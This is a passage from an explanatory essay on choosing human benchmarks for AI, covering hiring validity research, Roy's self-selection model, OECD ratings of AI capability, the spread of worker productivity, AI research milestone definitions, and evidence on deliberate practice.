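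Psychologists who study hiring have estimated many correlations of this kind, although mostly between the signal and later job performance rather than aptitude. For two decades the standard reference was a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of its figures were too high. The table gives the old and new estimates, with the correlation between each signal and cognitive ability where they report one:

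| Hiring signal | Correlation with performance, 1998 | Revised estimate | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 | – |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | – |

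If an employer hires people based on a test, the hires all have fairly high scores, so the test predicts performance less well among them than it would among all the applicants. Researchers correct for this, but the correction is disputed. When an employer hires the top half of scorers, the spread of scores among the hires is 60% of the applicants' spread, and the usual correction raises the observed correlation between scores and performance by 67%.

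Earlier reviews applied large corrections for selection to all their studies. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing staff whom the employer had almost certainly hired in some other way. Such hiring barely narrows the range of test scores. If the employer's method has a correlation of 0.5 or less with the test, the hires usually keep at least 90% of the applicants' spread. Some psychologists object that leaving a figure uncorrected is also a subjective decision, and one that lowers the estimate for cognitive ability, but it is hard to defend correcting for selection that mostly didn't happen.

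An employer who selects people for one quality gets a group that varies nearly as much as the applicants in most other qualities, which matters for human benchmarks.

A range of 0.3 to 0.5 looks about right for the correlation between a hiring signal and cognitive ability. Sackett and colleagues found no common signal with a correlation much above 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 with job performance is optimistic for any single signal. If an employer hired the top 10% of applicants on a structured interview, the average hire's expected performance would be at about the 77th percentile of applicants, compared with about the 63rd for an unstructured interview. Employers who combine signals do better. The average correlation across all combinations of five common signals is 0.47, only slightly lower than the 0.51 under the old figures. Results also vary by setting, and a structured interview's correlation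 with performance is below 0.18 in perhaps one setting in ten.

The arithmetic could put workers' aptitude too low or too high. It ranks the whole population, but real applicants have already been filtered by school and their own choices, and several filters together could select a group much further above average than one would. It also assumes that everyone the employer wants accepts the job, but the strongest candidates tend to have other offers. Still, for an ordinary job, an average aptitude between the 60th and 80th percentiles seems a fair guess. That difference is too small to explain why a translator can read a Portuguese contract and most adults can't, a gap that comes almost entirely from training.

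### When the best people choose other work

People in a job may even be worse at it than the average person. The economist A. D. Roy explained why in 1951 with a model in which people choose work by comparative advantage. They take the job that pays them most, given everything they can do, and they need not be better at that job than other people.

Take four people who could work as translators or carpenters. Both jobs pay by output, so what people could earn in a day measures their skill:

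| Person | As a translator | As a carpenter | Job chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $80 | Translator |
| B | $160 | $100 | Translator |
| C | $100 | $160 | Carpenter |
| D | $80 | $200 | Carpenter |

The average person here could earn $135 a day from translation, and the two who choose it earn $180. The carpenters are above average at carpentry by the same amount. Now take four people who could do data entry or practise law:

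| Person | In data entry | As a lawyer | Job chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | $120 | $300 | Lawyer |
| F | $110 | $200 | Lawyer |
| G | $100 | $80 | Data entry |
| H | $90 | $20 | Data entry |

Suppose the people in a group could earn an average of $105 from data entry, but the two fastest typists become lawyers, so those who do data entry average $95. A machine that matched the average data-entry worker would then be worse at data entry than the average person in the group.

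Whether people in a job are better or worse at it than average depends on how its skills are related to those of the alternative job, and on how much each varies. If earnings in both jobs follow bell curves, the people in job 1 are below average at it when ρ > σ₁/σ₂, where ρ is the correlation between what people could earn in the two jobs and σ₁ and σ₂ are the SDs of those earnings. Data entry meets this condition in the second example, because people differ about ten times as much in law as in data entry and the correlation is close to 1. Only one of the two jobs can meet it, the one where ability makes less difference to pay. Crossing guards may be a real case, if the people who became air traffic controllers would also have been unusually good crossing guards.

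Real jobs mix many skills, so a worker can be above the population average in one part of a job and below it in another. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate these skills by combining Roy's idea with US career histories. They group about 19,000 tasks from a government database of occupations into 38 kinds. A single kind of task takes up more than half of working time in only 2% of occupations.

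One way to estimate workers' skills is to compare what the same person earns in different jobs. Software engineers write code, and economists write both code and prose. If someone has worked as both, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and knowing that, we can use their pay as an economist to work out how well they write. Even someone who has only been an economist tells us something, since they presumably weren't good enough at coding to earn more as an engineer.

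### What the OECD compared AI with

The OECD has tried several of these reference groups. In 2021 it asked computer scientists to judge which questions AI could answer on its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday reading and arithmetic for adults in many countries. Nobody ran an AI system on the test. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports that the experts expected AI to answer about 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions. They disagreed more about numeracy, partly because some imagined a separate program for each kind of question and others imagined a single system for all of them.

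Those scores put AI close to adults at Level 3 in literacy, on a scale that runs up to Level 5. Since 90% of adults are at Level 3 or below, the OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults. That figure is generous to AI because it includes adults at Level 3, whom AI had only roughly matched. In numeracy, the share of adults AI could outperform was between 57% and 88%, depending on whether AI was placed at Level 2 or Level 3.

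The figures for the workforce were much lower, at 59% in literacy and 27% to 44% in numeracy. They count only workers who use the skill every day in their job and are no better at it than AI, so the gap is not evidence that workers have far better skills than other adults. A roofer who reads at Level 2 but seldom reads at work is counted in the 90% but not in the 59%. Elsewhere the OECD estimates that even in the best-placed countries, no more than a quarter of the workforce has the skills to outperform AI, so most workers were no better than AI at these skills.

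In July 2022 the OECD moved on to occupational tests. Its chapter *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how 12 experts judged whether AI could do 13 tasks from German and US exams for six occupations, including dental assistant, cosmetologist and metalworker. Their average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. A clear majority thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do another five, and the experts split on the remaining four. They were 35% confident that AI could do a manicure and 19% confident that it could do a chemical hair wave.

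One task was to build a 3D model with design software, but the instructions didn't identify the object. Some experts searched online for descriptions of the work so they could guess. A person in the job would know whether the firm made cups or cars, but an exam leaves out that kind of workplace knowledge. The OECD also noticed that tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings, perhaps because the difficult details were missing. A second attempt, in which experts rated AI on 18 underlying capabilities, caused more confusion, including about what "human level" meant on each scale.

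All these ratings predate ChatGPT, so they are now useful mainly for their methods. The experts expected AI to solve the entire literacy and numeracy tests by 2026. Once that happens, comparing AI with adults on these tests can't show anything more about jobs, because a machine with full marks in everyday reading may still be unable to do a paralegal's work.

A newer OECD measure compares AI with what each occupation requires, rather than with human scores, across nine cognitive, social and physical domains. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), it covers roughly 900 occupations and shows AI closest to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. This avoids choosing which humans to test, but someone still has to decide how much skill an occupation requires, which could mean enough to get hired or enough to do the job well.

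Scores for the general population show how common a skill is, and so how easily an employer could find it, but not whether any job depends on it. Scores for employed workers show the performance employers currently pay for. They mix beginners with veterans and omit people who could do the job but chose another. Scores for career experts and exceptional performers show how good the work can be, which matters for a difficult case, but reveal little about ordinary employment.

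Detailed tests are also hard to reuse across jobs. Dorsey and Oppler point out that a typical certification exam has 160 questions, so covering nearly 1,000 US occupations would take about 160,000 expert judgments, few of which would apply to any other occupation. They suggest sampling 16 to 23 occupations and checking whether broader descriptions of skills lead to the same conclusions.

### Which worker a machine has to beat

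The average adult is rarely the right benchmark for judging whether a machine could replace workers, because employers don't choose between a machine and a random adult. The exception is work that people would otherwise do themselves. A tourist reading a Portuguese menu would not hire a translator, so a machine only has to translate the menu better than the tourist could.

For paid work, the worker whom an employer is only just willing to hire or keep matters more as a benchmark than the average employee. In the invented test, a machine that scored 48 would be 10 points below the average of the ten employed translators. If it cost as much as a translator and could do the same range of work, an agency would still gain by replacing the two weakest, who scored 40 and 45. To replace all ten, the machine would have to beat the best translator's 76. At the average of 58, it would outscore five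 translators and match a sixth, but that score is no special threshold for the agency.

Costs shift these thresholds. AI Impacts imagined cheap machine haircuts, for example, and the weakest translators might keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Nielsen's advice to compare AI with "the human you have available" is close to the marginal standard, but he then used the average of the people who do the task.

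Experienced workers also have knowledge specific to their workplace. An agency filling a vacancy can compare the machine with a newcomer who doesn't know the clients either, but an agency considering a dismissal has to compare it with someone who has spent years learning what those clients want. A system could therefore be good enough to stop a firm from hiring well before it is good enough to cause layoffs, and a benchmark based on experienced staff would miss the effect on hiring.

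Exam designers already use a kind of marginal standard. In one common method, experts go through the questions in order of difficulty and mark the hardest one that a "minimally qualified" candidate would probably get right. As with the vocational exams that MIRI suggested, a machine that passes has matched a beginner, and only in what the exam covers. This standard is closer to the hiring decision than an average score is, but it leaves out the interview, the references and everything the candidate "will do".

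### How automation changes who is in the job

When employers start using machines, the group of people in a job changes, and so does the benchmark based on them. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models an occupation as a bundle of tasks. In this model, each worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation.

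If a machine takes over the hardest task in a job, people with less expertise can enter the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the workers who remain spend more of their time on the difficult ones, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

Computers took over different kinds of tasks in two clerical jobs. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping but still solved problems, while inventory clerks stopped doing calculations such as working out prices but still counted and stocked goods.

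| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, inventory clerks' pay was slightly higher than accounting clerks' in 1980 but about a third lower by 2018. By then, an AI system that matched "the average clerk" in both jobs would have had to meet a higher standard in one and a lower standard in the other.

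Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations. They scored how expert each task was from the words in its official description, counting rare, field-specific words as signs of expertise. Dispatchers, for example, lost the highly expert task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, while proofreaders lost the simple task of placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with an 18% increase in pay. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of about 5% over a decade, once they controlled for the number of tasks gained or lost.

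The pattern is statistically solid but leaves most of the variation between occupations unexplained. The measure also works badly for executives, whose job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Four occupations, including telephone operators, shrank drastically, which doesn't fit the model's assumption that some human tasks always remain. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because more productive clerks could do all the accounting anyone wanted.

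For human benchmarks, the most important limitation of this evidence is that it does not reliably separate a change in who does the job from a change in what the same kind of person earns. It suggests that both happened. Measuring how far the average clerk's ability moved between 1980 and 2018 would require clerks' test scores from both years.

Automation can also lower the expertise a job requires and later raise it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how warehouse software at companies like Amazon removed the thinking from inventory work and opened it to many more people. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining roles could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

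Freund and Mann model workers as having a separate skill level for each task, rather than ranking them from less to more expert, because a person can be good at one task and poor at another. In their simulations of how language models affect office jobs, the people who leave are those who were especially good at processing records, which a machine now does. Those who are better with customers stay and gain. Newcomers whose weakness at processing records had kept them out gain the most. These results are simulated rather than observed, but they imply that a human baseline for record processing would fall after automation, even if the people in the job became better at the job as a whole.

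A comparison with "the average worker" needs a date. Suppose a machine that scores 60 takes over the easier translation work, and every translator who scored below 60 leaves. Those who remain average 70. The machine used to be 2 points above the average translator and is now 10 points below, although it has not changed. A tester who wants to track progress should keep the old reference group, such as the translators of 2022, while an agency deciding whom to employ next year needs the new one.

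## How far typical and exceptional workers are apart

A machine that has just passed the median worker in a job may be close to the best worker or still far behind, depending on how much workers in that job differ in performance. The size of that difference varies a lot between jobs.

### Spread and job complexity

In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) measured the standard deviation (SD) of workers' output as a percentage of average output. The SD was about 19% in jobs of low complexity, where workers have little information to process. If the average packer fills 100 boxes a day, a packer one SD above average fills about 119. The SD rose to 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in jobs of high complexity. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

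These figures give the ratio of an exceptional worker's output to a typical worker's. On a bell curve, the median equals the mean, and the 99th percentile is 2.33 SD above it. In a highly complex job, a worker at the 99th percentile therefore produces 2.1 times as much as the median worker (1 + 2.33 × 0.48).

| Job complexity | SD as a share of mean output | 99th percentile ÷ median, bell curve | 99th percentile ÷ median, log-normal curve |
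|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| High | 48% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The last column assumes that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, which gives output itself a longer upper tail. Output in the complex jobs can't follow an exact bell curve, because with an SD of 48% about 2% of workers would have negative output.

Hunter and colleagues removed the estimated effect of measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are. They also corrected for the way hiring narrows the spread in performance among staff. Their results therefore describe something closer to the pool of applicants than to the staff, and the gap between a typical and an exceptional employee is probably a little narrower than the table suggests.

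### Bell curve or heavy tail

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) rejected the bell curve as a description of individual performance. They studied 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and a Pareto distribution, or power law, fitted better than a bell curve in 186 of them. In a Pareto distribution, the number of people who reach a given output falls by the same factor each time that output doubles. For example, if a quarter of the researchers with at least five articles have at least ten, then a quarter of those with at least ten have at least twenty. On a bell curve, that share shrinks with each doubling, so extremely productive people almost never occur.

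Most of the people in the data were researchers, 490,185 of them in 54 fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles each researcher published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. For entertainers they mostly used award nominations, and for politicians they used election wins or time in office. They left out supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve.

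They compared the number of people more than three SD above the mean with the number a bell curve predicts:

| Group | People | Threshold | Bell curve predicts | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more articles | about 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| US Representatives | 8,976 | More than 13 terms | at most 13 | 173 |

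In each row, 1.8% or 1.9% of the group passed the threshold, against 0.13% on a bell curve. This is strong evidence against a bell curve for these counts but weak evidence for a power law, because an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail than a power law, would also put 1.8% of people more than three SD above the mean. O'Boyle and Aguinis tested only the bell curve and the Pareto curve, so the Pareto curve could fit the data better than the bell curve and still fit poorly.

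The critics think the tails come from the choice of measures. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, list seven conditions a measure must meet before anyone can draw conclusions from the shape of its distribution. For example, it should cover the full range of performers in comparable jobs over a fixed period, and combine many behaviours. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they found that measures that broke these conditions could produce heavily skewed results, while those that came closer to meeting them fitted a bell curve better.

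Many of the 2012 samples violate at least one condition. The researcher counts leave out everyone who never published in a top journal, and the Emmy counts leave out every actor who was never nominated. Such omissions can produce a long tail on their own. If skill followed a perfect bell curve but only the top 10% of people got into the data, about 1.4% of them would be more than three SD above their own group's mean. That is ten times the share on a full bell curve and not far below the shares in the table.

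Career totals also mix people who lasted one season with people who lasted twenty. O'Boyle and Aguinis checked for this by looking at athletes within one team and one season, and the Pareto curve still fitted better in 84 of 94 comparisons. But each comparison had only 9 to 30 athletes, and counting goals within a football team compares defenders with strikers.

The critics' conditions also bias the result. Adding up many loosely related behaviours tends to produce a bell curve however each behaviour is distributed, and a supervisor's five-point scale cannot record that one person sold ten times as much as another. To some extent, one side is measuring how well people work and the other what they achieve. A test score is closer to how well people work, but someone forecasting scientific discoveries needs to know what they achieve.

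Aguinis later moved away from the power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distribution shapes on 229 samples, which included bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers as well as writers and athletes. An exponential tail was the most likely description of 75% of the samples. The best workers' share of output depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. In a power law that Joo and colleagues use as an illustration, the top 10% of workers produce 99.5% of all output. They produce 33% in a plain exponential distribution and 18% on the bell curve for highly complex jobs.

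An exponential shape seems the best guess for counts of achievements. Even in a plain exponential distribution, a person at the 99th percentile produces 6.6 times as much as the median person.

### How modest advantages multiply

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley proposed one reason why researchers' output is so uneven. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* reports that the publication and patent counts he collected from laboratories and university departments were log-normally distributed. He suggested that to publish a paper, a researcher has to succeed at eight steps in a row: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal and persisting with any required changes.

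If p₁ is a person's chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, the rate at which that person publishes is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone who is 25% better than average at every hurdle therefore publishes 1.25⁸, or about 6 times as much as average, and someone who is 50% better publishes about 26 times as much. A single weakness greatly reduces this advantage. A researcher who is 25% better than average at seven hurdles but half as good as average at the eighth publishes only 2.4 times as much as average.

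The model produces a log-normal curve because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and sums of many separate quantities tend towards a bell curve.

Few people have an advantage at every step, just as few would be above the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If abilities are correlated, more people are good at every step, which widens the spread in output. Suppose the logarithm of each ability has an SD of 0.2, so that someone one SD above the median is about 22% better at that step. If the abilities are uncorrelated, a researcher at the 99th percentile of output publishes 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 16.

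Shockley also noticed that pay varies less than output. The best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing at least ten times as much, so hiring the best researchers is good value. Methods that infer skill from earnings, such as Freund and Mann's, could therefore underestimate the gap at the top.

The model implies that a machine far better than people at seven of eight steps is of little use if it nearly always fails at the eighth. If a human colleague does that step instead, the machine's strengths at the other seven count in full.

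### The ten-times programmer

The best-known claim about exceptional workers is that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, a blog post from the software consultancy Construx, defends it by citing a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. They studied professional programmers with an average of seven years' experience and reported that the worst took about 20 times as long as the best to write code and more than 25 times as long to debug it.

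The famous 28-to-1 ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers comes from a 1966 experiment with 12 people. Prechelt (1999) went back to its raw data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. The ratio is based on one task, in which each programmer wrote a program to find the way through a 20-by-20 maze and then debugged it. Six debugged at an interactive terminal, and the other six submitted their work and waited two hours for each result. The slowest programmer took 170 hours and the fastest took 6.

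That ratio compares people working under different conditions. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the programmers used assembly language, which is close to machine code, instead of the recommended high-level language, JTS. Two of them were the slowest of all, and without these three the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. Dickey adds in *Programmer variability* that only eight of the 12 already knew JTS and that one group had 4.6 times as much interactive computing experience as the other.

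Lampson (1967) criticised the original study for not considering what its numbers meant, but the numbers spread anyway. The Computer Boys, a website on the history of computing, describes Laurent Bossavit's account of how data from one very limited study gradually came to be accepted as fact.

We can learn little about the best programmers from the ratio between the best and the worst, even if it is correct. Prechelt found that the high ratios in this experiment usually came from one very slow person, so the data are better evidence that a few programmers take ten times as long as their colleagues than that a few are ten times as fast.

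Prechelt then pooled results from 61 tasks and 614 people. The median person in the slower half of a group typically took about twice as long as the median person in the faster half. The same comparison between the slowest and fastest quarters usually gave a ratio of 2 or 3. Many of these people were computer science students with similar training, so working programmers may differ more. But a 1984 field study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations gave a similar ratio of 1.9 between the two halves.

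Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports that one group of Java programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours, so the longest time was 17 times the shortest. The 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th. A programmer at the 90th percentile, who was slower than most of the group, took 3.7 times as long as the median. Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but the 3.7 ratio compares slow programmers with the median and doesn't measure how far ahead the good ones are.

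Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, avoids this problem by measuring productivity as one divided by the time a developer takes. He used 21 programming tasks, and developers had to fix any solution that was not good enough, so nobody could save time by handing in poor work. The standard deviation of productivity averaged 55% of the mean, and the top half of developers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. A log-normal curve was among the best fits to the distribution of productivity.

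With that curve and that SD, a developer at the 99th percentile is 3.3 times as productive as the median developer and 11 times as productive as one at the 1st percentile. "Ten times" is therefore about right for the best programmer in a hundred compared with the worst. Only about one programmer in 270,000 would be ten times as productive as the median, though a fitted curve is unreliable that far out. These experiments also give everyone the same task, so they can't measure the productivity of a programmer who saves a company a year by realising that it doesn't need the software.

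### Skill, luck, resources and position

In Jørgensen's data, about 30% of the variance in productivity came from the same developer doing better on some tasks than on others, rather than from differences in skill between developers. Removing that variance lowers the SD from 55% of the mean to about 46%, very close to Hunter and colleagues' 48% for highly complex jobs, which also excludes measurement error. On these figures, a developer who performs 2 SD above average on one task should be only about 1.4 SD above average on the next. A benchmark based on the best human attempt at a single task therefore reflects some good luck as well as skill. Bill Nichols, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, also found evidence against the idea that some programmers are inherently far more productive than others (SEI Podcasts, 2020).

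Measured performance also depends on a worker's position. A baseball shortstop makes more fielding errors than a right fielder partly because more balls come to him, so O'Boyle and Aguinis compared players only with others in the same position. They also counted home runs instead of runs batted in, which depend on whether teammates have reached base. They made no such correction for scientists. Each author got full credit for an article, so the head of a large laboratory could score highly on papers that other people mostly wrote. Several readers of the post on Shockley made a similar objection to his model, arguing that early success brings grants and staff, which would produce a skewed distribution even among equally able people.

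Jørgensen describes a company where almost 200 programmers worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as everyone else. The top programmer completed 8.3%, roughly 16 times an equal share. These figures may overstate differences in skill, because some people did not work on the application full time and managers tend to give urgent problems to whoever knows the code. If the programmers had differed only as much as the developers in Jørgensen's experiments, the top quarter would have completed about 2.3 times as many tasks per person as the rest.

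The remaining gap could reflect hours, familiarity with the code, how managers assigned work, or differences in skill that short experiments don't measure. The company's records can't show how much each contributed. A machine as skilled as the top programmer would not necessarily get the same results, because it would start without that person's knowledge of the system and standing in the firm.

### How the spread changes a forecast

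Some forecasts of AI progress use the gap between typical and exceptional people as a unit. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast it will improve after that. Its first major milestone is an "Automated Coder" that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The later milestones depend on "research taste", which means judgement in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

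A "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the top human researcher in taste and can fully automate AI research. A "Superintelligent AI Researcher" is ahead of the project's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. The model's definition of artificial superintelligence uses the same method, with the gap between the best humans and the median professional across virtually all cognitive tasks.

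Under these definitions, the wider the gap between typical and exceptional workers, the more capable a machine has to be to count as superintelligent. How much more depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose the top researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and a machine has to exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the two. If the gap is a ratio, the machine has to multiply the top researcher's result by four twice, which gives 64 times the median. If the gap is a difference, it equals three times the median, so the machine has to add six times the median to the top researcher's result, which gives 10 times the median.

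| Top researcher ÷ median (invented) | Superintelligent researcher ÷ median, gap as a ratio | Superintelligent researcher ÷ median, gap as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 28 |

If researchers differ widely in judgement, an AI system with the judgement of a median researcher has further to go before it matches the best one, but it will speed up research more once it does. Programming speed and publication counts are poor guides to how widely researchers differ in judgement, because neither isolates it. Testing directly how well people and machines choose experiments would be more informative.

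Extrapolating beyond the human range is harder to defend, because there are no people there to measure. Curves that give roughly the same estimates for ordinary workers can give very different ones for extremes. With Hunter and colleagues' figure for complex jobs, the best worker in a million produces 3.3 times as much as the median worker on a bell curve and 8.7 times as much on a log-normal curve. A superintelligent researcher would be even further from the median.

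The model's developers share some of these doubts. They based only some of its parameters on data and describe the rest as intuitive guesses, and they call its translation from AI research skill to general ability very rough. One developer trusts the model's forecast of when automation will arrive more than its forecast of how fast progress will be afterward. With another developer's settings, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware production and the wider economy.

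Another reason for caution is that nobody can clear one of Shockley's hurdles more than 100% of the time. If the median researcher clears each of the eight hurdles 80% of the time, a flawless researcher making the same number of attempts would publish only 6 times as much. If the median researcher clears each one half the time, the limit is 256 times as much. An AI system could exceed either limit by making far more attempts, but in AI research those attempts need computing power, and the model's developers expect a shortage of it to slow progress once coding takes little effort.

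## How much of expert skill comes from practice and how much from talent

Psychologists disagree about how much of a career expert's lead over the general population comes from training and how much from aptitude. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who studied eminent British families, thought that practice improves people only up to an inherited limit.

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) attributed expert skill to deliberate practice, meaning effortful training designed to improve performance, which they distinguished from work and play. They argued that doing a job for a long time isn't enough to bring people to their best. They cited typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when a bonus rewarded them for it.

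### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and colleagues tested their theory on violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mostly produced teachers.

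The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week, accounting for every 15 minutes, and rated how much various activities improved their playing. Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone their highest rating.

By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good violinists for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by the same age. Nobody could check these memories directly. The students overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week compared with their diaries, but all three groups did so by similar amounts.

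Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice could "largely" account for differences in performance. They rejected "any important role for innate ability", with a few exceptions such as height in sport, but accepted that inherited temperament might affect how much hard work a person can sustain. The violin data fit this theory, but they also fit the idea that talented children practise more because they enjoy it and their parents encourage them. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to rule that out.

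By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, which the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned into a "10,000-hour rule" for becoming an expert. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reject the rule in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

### Practice in 88 studies

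Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies covering 11,135 people. For each field, they estimated the correlation between people's accumulated hours of practice and their performance. The square of that correlation is the share of variance that practice explains, where variance is the SD squared. They revised their results in a *Corrigendum* (2018), and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the new figures:

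| Field | Variance explained by practice, 2014 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions matters most for comparing machines with workers, but it has the least evidence behind it. It comes from seven results and 321 people, including programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 6%. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that deliberate practice is harder to define in a profession than in music, and that some people may have known more than others before they started the job.

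Practice also explained more of the variance for predictable activities such as running (24%) than for unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency (4%). The result also depended on how studies counted hours. Practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers logged the hours as they happened. Logs are presumably more accurate, though no study has kept one for an expert's whole development.

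### What a share of variance measures

A share of variance describes differences among the people in a particular group. It doesn't show how much of any one person's skill came from practice. Suppose that every thousand hours of practice adds 6 points to anyone's score on a music test. Talent also raises or lowers scores, with an SD of 10 points, and has no connection with how much people practise. The share that practice explains then depends on who takes the test:

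| Group | SD of practice hours | Variance from practice | Variance from talent | Share explained by practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians with exactly 10,000 hours each | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Students with similar training | 1,000 | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| Beginners and professionals together | 4,000 | 576 | 100 | 85% |

Practice has added 60 points to the score of every musician in the first group, so it explains none of the differences between their scores. Real elite groups show a similar pattern. In sports, according to Hambrick and colleagues, practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among athletes at national level or above. Hardly anyone reaches that level without training hard, so these athletes differ less in how much they practice than people in general do.

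Practice can greatly improve a person's skill even if it explains little about who is best. In an early experiment by Ericsson, one college student trained for more than 200 hours and increased the number of random digits he could remember from 7 to 79. His result can't show whether someone else would have reached 79 in half the time.

Small shares can also sound less important than they are. The 24% for games corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. If hours and performance follow bell curves, a player who has practised one standard deviation more than the mean should perform, on average, at about the 69th percentile.

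The unexplained 76% includes errors in people's memories of their practice, differences in teaching, starting age and luck, so it isn't a measure of talent. If talented players choose to practise more, some of the 24% reflects talent.

### The violin study repeated

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, in three groups of 13. In the original study, the interviewers may have known which students were the best, and the students knew the purpose of the research. Either could have influenced the estimates. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know there were different groups.

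By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good violinists for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant, but most of the best violinists had practised less than the good group's average. One of the best had practised for 3,978 hours and one of the good violinists for 21,268.

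Macnamara and Maitra report that practice explained 26% of the variance in their Cleveland replication, compared with 48% in the original Berlin study. That comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because applying their three-group calculation to the averages and test statistics from 1993 gives about 38% for Berlin. But the 26% counts any difference in hours between the groups, including the fact that the good violinists practiced more than the best, which contradicts the theory. If we count only a steady rise in hours from the weakest group to the strongest, practice explains about 12% of the variance in Cleveland and still 38% in Berlin.

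Both samples are small, and the Cleveland students had entered far more competitions, so they may have been better players overall. The two studies agree that serious violinists practise much more than less accomplished ones, but it now looks doubtful that practice also separates the best from the good.

### The dispute over what counts as practice

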